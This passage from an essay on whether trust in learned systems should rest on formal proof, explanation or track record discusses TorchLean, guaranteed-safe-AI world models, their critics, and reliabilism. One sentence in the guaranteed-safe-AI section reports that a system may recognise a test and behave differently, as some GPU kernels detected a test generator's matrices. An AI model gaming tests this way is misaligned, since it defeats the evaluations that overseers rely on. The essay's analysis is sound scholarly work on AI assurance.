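TorchLean is an attempt to remove these conversions. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework for writing, training and verifying networks inside Lean. The team includes the developers of FloatLib and the leaders of α,β-CROWN. A developer defines the network once, in a style similar to PyTorch, and the definition works with several kinds of numbers, as in LeanLJ. The developer can use real numbers to prove theorems about the network, use intervals to compute bounds, or run the network on a model of single-precision arithmetic that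 specifies every bit of each result.

George and colleagues proved that their method computes gradients correctly for any network built from the operations they support, provided that the slope of each operation is correct. They also proved that their single-precision arithmetic correctly rounds the exact result of each basic operation, as long as nothing overflows. These theorems begin to connect the exact network with one that could run on a computer. Other verifiers can do the difficult search for bounds, and Lean then rechecks the bounds against the shared definition, so a bug in another verifier cannot lead Lean to accept a false property as a theorem.

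TorchLean also covers networks that replace an equation solver. It can bound the residual over a whole region of inputs, whereas a residual check tests one answer at a time. For a scientist, such bounds may be more useful than robustness guarantees.

So far the proofs are modest. On 30 robustness problems for a small network that reads handwritten digits, Lean proved none using interval bounds and six using linear bounds. An outside tool found bounds that would settle 13, but these count as TorchLean results only if Lean rechecks them. To save time, the Lean checks used the computer's own floating-point arithmetic, which Lean cannot reason about.

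Speed is the main obstacle to using the fully specified arithmetic. In one test, part of the training of a small controller took about 0.015 seconds in Python and about 1,212 seconds in TorchLean's single-precision model, roughly 80,000 times as long. For larger networks, TorchLean therefore offers fast code for graphics processors. Nobody has proved that this code matches the definition, and George and colleagues explicitly assume that it does, though they can test it. When a network runs on this code, the trusted base includes the graphics routines and the order in which they add numbers.

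## Should trust in a learned system rest on proof, explanation or track record?

A proof that a network keeps its outputs within certain limits doesn't show that acting on those outputs is safe. People who rely on a learned system want to know what effects it will have, but they disagree about what should convince them. Some want a proof that covers those effects as well as the outputs. Others want an explanation of how the system reaches its answers, or evidence that it usually gets them right.

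### A proof that includes the world

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose the most ambitious use of proof. They want safety-critical AI systems to come with a quantitative guarantee, which requires three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
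- a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

The usual proofs about networks relate inputs to outputs, so they don't require a model of the world. To prove that a network meets a requirement about outcomes, such as "never harm a patient", one must also describe how its outputs lead to those outcomes.

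Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees because they think tests rely on assumptions that are too strong. They write that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without its test driver intervening, it probably fails less than once in a million miles under the same conditions. This overstates what the test shows, since a car that failed once per million miles on average would pass 37% of the time. The conditions can also change, for instance if other drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them. And a system may recognise a test and behave differently, much as some of the GPU kernels detected the test generator's matrices.

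The heated rod shows what such a guarantee covers. Suppose an AI controls the heater, and the specification requires every part of the rod to stay at or below 110 degrees. The world model is the original equation, with ice at both ends. It predicts a peak of 100 degrees at the heater's standard setting, and the peak rises in proportion to the setting. The verifier proves that the AI never sets the heater above 1.1 times the standard setting, so the temperature in the world model never exceeds 110 degrees.

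Now suppose the ice at one end melts, leaving that end in still air, which carries off almost no heat. Nearly all the heat then has to leave through the other end, and at the standard setting the dry end settles at about 314 degrees. The proof is still correct, but it applies only to a rod with ice at both ends.

Rechecking the proof would not reveal the problem. Someone has to validate the world model by comparing it with the rod under the conditions in which the AI will run. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that people must be able to "trust the correctness of this world model", so they would like people to be able to read and understand it.

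A more cautious world model would help, such as one that allows each end of the rod to have any temperature from 0 to 20 degrees. The verifier would then have to prove that the limit holds for every combination of end temperatures, and the AI would have to keep the heater at or below 0.9 times the standard setting. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people the same way, because nobody can predict human behaviour exactly. The proof would have to cover every behaviour in a stated set. Observations would still be needed to check whether the ends of the rod stay below 20 degrees, or whether people stay within the set.

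Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. A trained black-box simulator ranks near the bottom, and would need validating as much as the AI it helps to check. Models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models that provably follow from the laws of physics rank higher still. Even these need data. For example, whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that the laws of physics alone don't determine.

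The top level of the ranking has no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world. Max Tegmark, who co-wrote the paper, gives an example that fits this level in his talk *Provably Safe AI*. An automated method extracted Python code from a network that had learned to add, and the researchers then proved in Dafny that the code adds any numbers correctly. The proof needs no world model because addition, unlike the effect of a drug, is the same everywhere.

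### Can anyone build a good enough world model?

Uncertainty about the world model can be part of the guarantee. Suppose a proof covers n steps, and the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the real system then meets its specification with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

For 1,000 steps, an ε of 0.001 guarantees a probability of only 37%. Reaching 99% requires an ε of about 0.00001. To be 95% confident that ε is that low from random trials alone, a team would need about 300,000 trials in which the world model made no error. The team therefore still has to do a lot of testing, but of the world model instead of the AI. This can be worthwhile because one well-tested model of an aircraft can be used to check many different controllers, and much of the evidence for the model comes from established physics.

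Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that anyone will soon build good enough models of the most serious threats. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The check covered software bugs, but not the landing itself or a short circuit in the computer. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so even a perfect proof of the software would leave about 80% of the risk.

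Biology is harder to model than a landing. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a system that approves a DNA sequence for manufacture only if the risk of harmful use is below a set limit. Dickson argues that such a system would require predicting what a new virus does in a human body. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Dickson adds that a buyer can't easily tell whether a machine is the one the proof describes.

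A reader's comment on the essay objects that Dickson attacks a more extreme proposal than the one Dalrymple and colleagues made. The objection is fair for one of their examples, a machine that provably can't make certain pathogens. That proof might need only a list of forbidden sequences and no simulated body, although it would not cover a dangerous sequence missing from the list. The objection fails for their broader example, which does need a model of how molecular structure relates to disease. Dickson also overstates the proposal by treating it as mostly a demand for zero failures, since its definition allows a limit on the probability of failure.

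To the objection that the world is too complex to model, Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would itself show that accurate models are possible. This argument is unconvincing because an attacker needs only one plan that works and can adjust it along the way, whereas a guarantee has to cover everything that might go wrong.

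Their better reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit, so people can argue about them and monitor them while the system runs. On the rod, a thermometer at each end could turn off the heater when the ice melts. You can't simply turn off the controller of a moving car, so Dalrymple and colleagues want a trustworthy backup that can bring such a system to a safe state.

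The specification raises similar problems because "harm" is hard to define, so developers may use a substitute that is easier to measure. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a substitute that normally tracks harm well can stop doing so once a capable system optimises for it. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, supports formal verification as one method among several but argues that many papers promise too much.

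The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple initially led. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) announced that it had stopped choosing teams to develop the machine-learning part because it expected general progress in AI to supply many of the necessary capabilities "by default". That expectation was reasonable for proof writing, which AI agents now do well. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme is moving towards applications in 2026, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics. Both fields suit the approach because programs and chip designs are already formal objects, and many useful specifications for them need only a small world model.

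### What can an explanation show?

People who ask for an explanation are usually worried about what the philosopher Paul Humphreys called epistemic opacity. A process is epistemically opaque to someone who doesn't know all the steps that matter for justifying its result. It is essentially opaque if no human could know them all. Durán and Formanek distinguish between having no access to the steps and having access to far too many to check. A complete log of a computation solves only the first problem.

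On a grid with a million points, the rod program is opaque in this sense, because nobody could follow all its arithmetic. But a programmer can explain any single operation. For example, the program subtracts two neighbouring temperatures because heat flows from the hotter point to the colder one. In a network trained to predict rod temperatures, a multiplication by a weight of 0.37 has no such explanation, because training set the weight to reduce the loss.

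Training is also hard to understand. In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) distinguish two kinds of opacity. Prediction opacity is not knowing what real-world patterns the trained function contains, and learning opacity is not understanding how training produced that function. Designers can record every weight at every step and still face learning opacity. Stein and Raidl trace it to three features of training: the result can depend heavily on the starting weights, each update depends on the results of earlier ones, and the process is sensitive to the data. Removing these features would change how networks learn, so some of the opacity may be permanent.

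Simulations can be opaque in a similar way. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, quote Eric Winsberg's remark that climate modellers don't always fully understand why their models succeed or fail. They argue that the same is true of simulations of the hot plasma around the black hole at the centre of our galaxy.

Researchers have developed many methods for explaining trained networks. A saliency map, for example, highlights the parts of an image that most affected the output. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the network does. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that a faithful explanation of a reliable network doesn't show how the world works. Reliability tests compare the network's outputs with what happened, and faithfulness tests compare the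 explanation with the network, but neither compares the network's workings with the mechanism in the world.

Networks trained to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays did well on held-out images, but saliency maps showed that they relied partly on the edges of the images and on the markers that distinguish left from right. Swapping the markers between positive and negative images changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. The positive and negative images had come from different sources, which the markers helped to identify. The networks' performance fell by about half at new hospitals.

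The maps are worth making because they helped expose this fault. But a map highlights a marker the same way it highlights a cloudy patch of lung. People recognised the problem because they knew where the images came from and what radiologists look for.

Testing might never reveal that a network relies on a misleading clue. Suppose staff in every hospital position sick patients differently from healthy ones. A network that uses the position and a network that uses the lungs would then give the same answers on every available image, so collecting more images would not distinguish them. An image of a sick patient in the position usual for healthy patients would, but no such case occurs naturally. Researchers have to create one, perhaps by adding signs of disease to an image without changing the position, which requires prior knowledge of the disease.

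Even a model that predicts perfectly may not work the way nature does. One program can add the numbers from 1 to n one at a time, and another can calculate n(n + 1)/2. They agree for every n. If a natural process accumulates its total one item at a time, a faithful explanation of the second program still misdescribes that process. Oreskes and colleagues had argued that a good match with data can't prove a model true, and Oh and Jin show that explaining the model doesn't prove it true either.

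One possible answer is to build the known mechanism into the network, so that it can represent only processes of the right kind. Oh and Jin reply that the knowledge then comes from the people who chose the design. The design also leaves open how the network carries out each part of the mechanism.

Under their argument, explanations can still suggest hypotheses. If a saliency map repeatedly highlights an unfamiliar feature of the lung, doctors can investigate that feature. The criticism applies to anyone who treats the map itself as a discovery about the disease, but not to the many scientists who already follow up explanations with experiments.

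### Trust without following the steps

Oh and Jin accept that reliable predictions can justify believing the predictions themselves, even if nobody can explain them. Durán and Formanek developed this idea for simulations. They start from the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. On their version, computational reliabilism, researchers may believe a simulation's results if the simulation gives trustworthy results most of the time. They accept four sources of evidence for this:

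- verification and validation, which they regard as stronger than expert knowledge;
- robustness analysis, which checks whether models with different structures give the same result;
- the history of methods that have succeeded or failed in earlier programs;
- expert knowledge, which is weak on its own.

Researchers must also have reasons to trust each source. Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where this chain of reasons ends.

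Durán and Formanek illustrate robustness with two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one that follows individuals and one that follows whole populations. The simulations closely matched on when the epidemic would peak, though the share of people affected was 5–10% higher in the population simulation. Durán and Formanek take the match as good evidence about the real timing. However, both simulations used the same starting conditions, so an error there could have shifted both peaks.

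*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the view to algorithms in general, including learned models, and sorts the indicators of reliability into three types. Technical performance includes accuracy, error handling and data quality. Scientific practice covers expert knowledge and how well the algorithm draws on established theories and concepts. The social type includes debate, replication and other scrutiny by the scientific community. None of these is enough by itself, and their importance varies from case to case.

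A notorious network shows why Durán doesn't rely on accuracy alone. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained it on about 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish people convicted of crimes or wanted by the police from everyone else. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure, meaning it would rank a random member of the first group above a random member of the second about 95% of the time. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random, performance fell to chance, as it should. Durán still considers the network unreliable for identifying criminals, because who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and the network had no connection to accepted knowledge about crime.

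Durán contrasts this with BenevolentAI, a system that suggested the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19. The system used established knowledge about how genes, diseases and drugs are related. Other scientists then warned that the drug could weaken patients' defences against other viruses, and the team accepted that it might be unsuitable for some people. Durán considers this kind of criticism part of what makes a result trustworthy.

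### Which cases count?

For Durán, reliability is a tendency to give true outputs over an appropriate range of cases, and past successes are only evidence of it. But it is hard to decide which range is appropriate. The network discussed earlier succeeds on 99.99% of the supplier's rods, but it fails on every copper rod and only on those. A copper rod belongs both to the class of all the supplier's rods and to the class of copper rods, so whether the prediction for it comes from a reliable process depends on which class we choose. Philosophers call this the generality problem.

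Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, had a similar problem in practice. Durán reports that it did well in the United States, although some claims about it were exaggerated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or nearly matched the best judgement of local doctors. The mismatches may reflect differences in medical practice between countries rather than errors by the system, but success in one country was not enough to justify trust in another. Durán concludes that an algorithm may be reliable only locally.

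Defining reliability as a tendency correctly makes the network unreliable on the copper rods even before anyone tried one. But the definition doesn't help a user who has no results for copper, just as a weather model's good global scores didn't show that it would fail on unusually strong storms.

To choose the right class, people need to know which differences matter. They know from physics that a rod's conductivity affects its temperature and its serial number doesn't, but they couldn't learn this from the success rate alone. Trusting a system in a new situation therefore depends on much the same knowledge that Dalrymple and colleagues want to put into a world model. Durán allows such knowledge among the indicators of reliability but doesn't say how to weigh the indicators when they conflict.

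Another option is to check individual results. Doboszewski and Elder would trust opaque methods in black-hole imaging only where other methods provide independent checks. Machine learning is attractive because the Event Horizon Telescope collects data faster than astronomers can analyse them, and its 2019 image used data from 2017. Astronomers could compare a network's image with one that existing algorithms make from the same data. The check is weaker if both methods depend on the same simulations. Doboszewski and Elder worry mainly about the quality of the simulations that networks for imaging the black hole at the centre of our galaxy depend on, rather than the networks' opacity.

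### Different claims need different evidence

A hospital that is thinking of buying a network to read chest X-rays might want to make several claims about it.

| Claim | Evidence that could support it | How the hospital could still be misled |
|---|---|---|
| No slight change in brightness alters the diagnosis for this image | Proof | The diagnosis may be wrong to begin with |
| The network relies on the lungs, not on the markers | A faithful explanation, with tests on altered images | It may rely on something in the lungs that has nothing to do with the disease |
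| The network detects the disease in 90% of patients like ours | Tests on the hospital's own patients | The patients or the scanners may change |
| The feature that the network uses is part of how the disease works | Experiments on the disease, perhaps prompted by an explanation | The experiments may have missed another cause |
| Using the network will not harm patients | Trials in practice, or a proof with a validated world model | Doctors may come to use it differently |

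Even a perfectly accurate network might not be safe. A doctor could trust its answer too much and miss a second illness that the network was never trained to find. A proof of safety would therefore need a model of how doctors respond to the network, and the hospital could validate that model only by watching doctors use the network.
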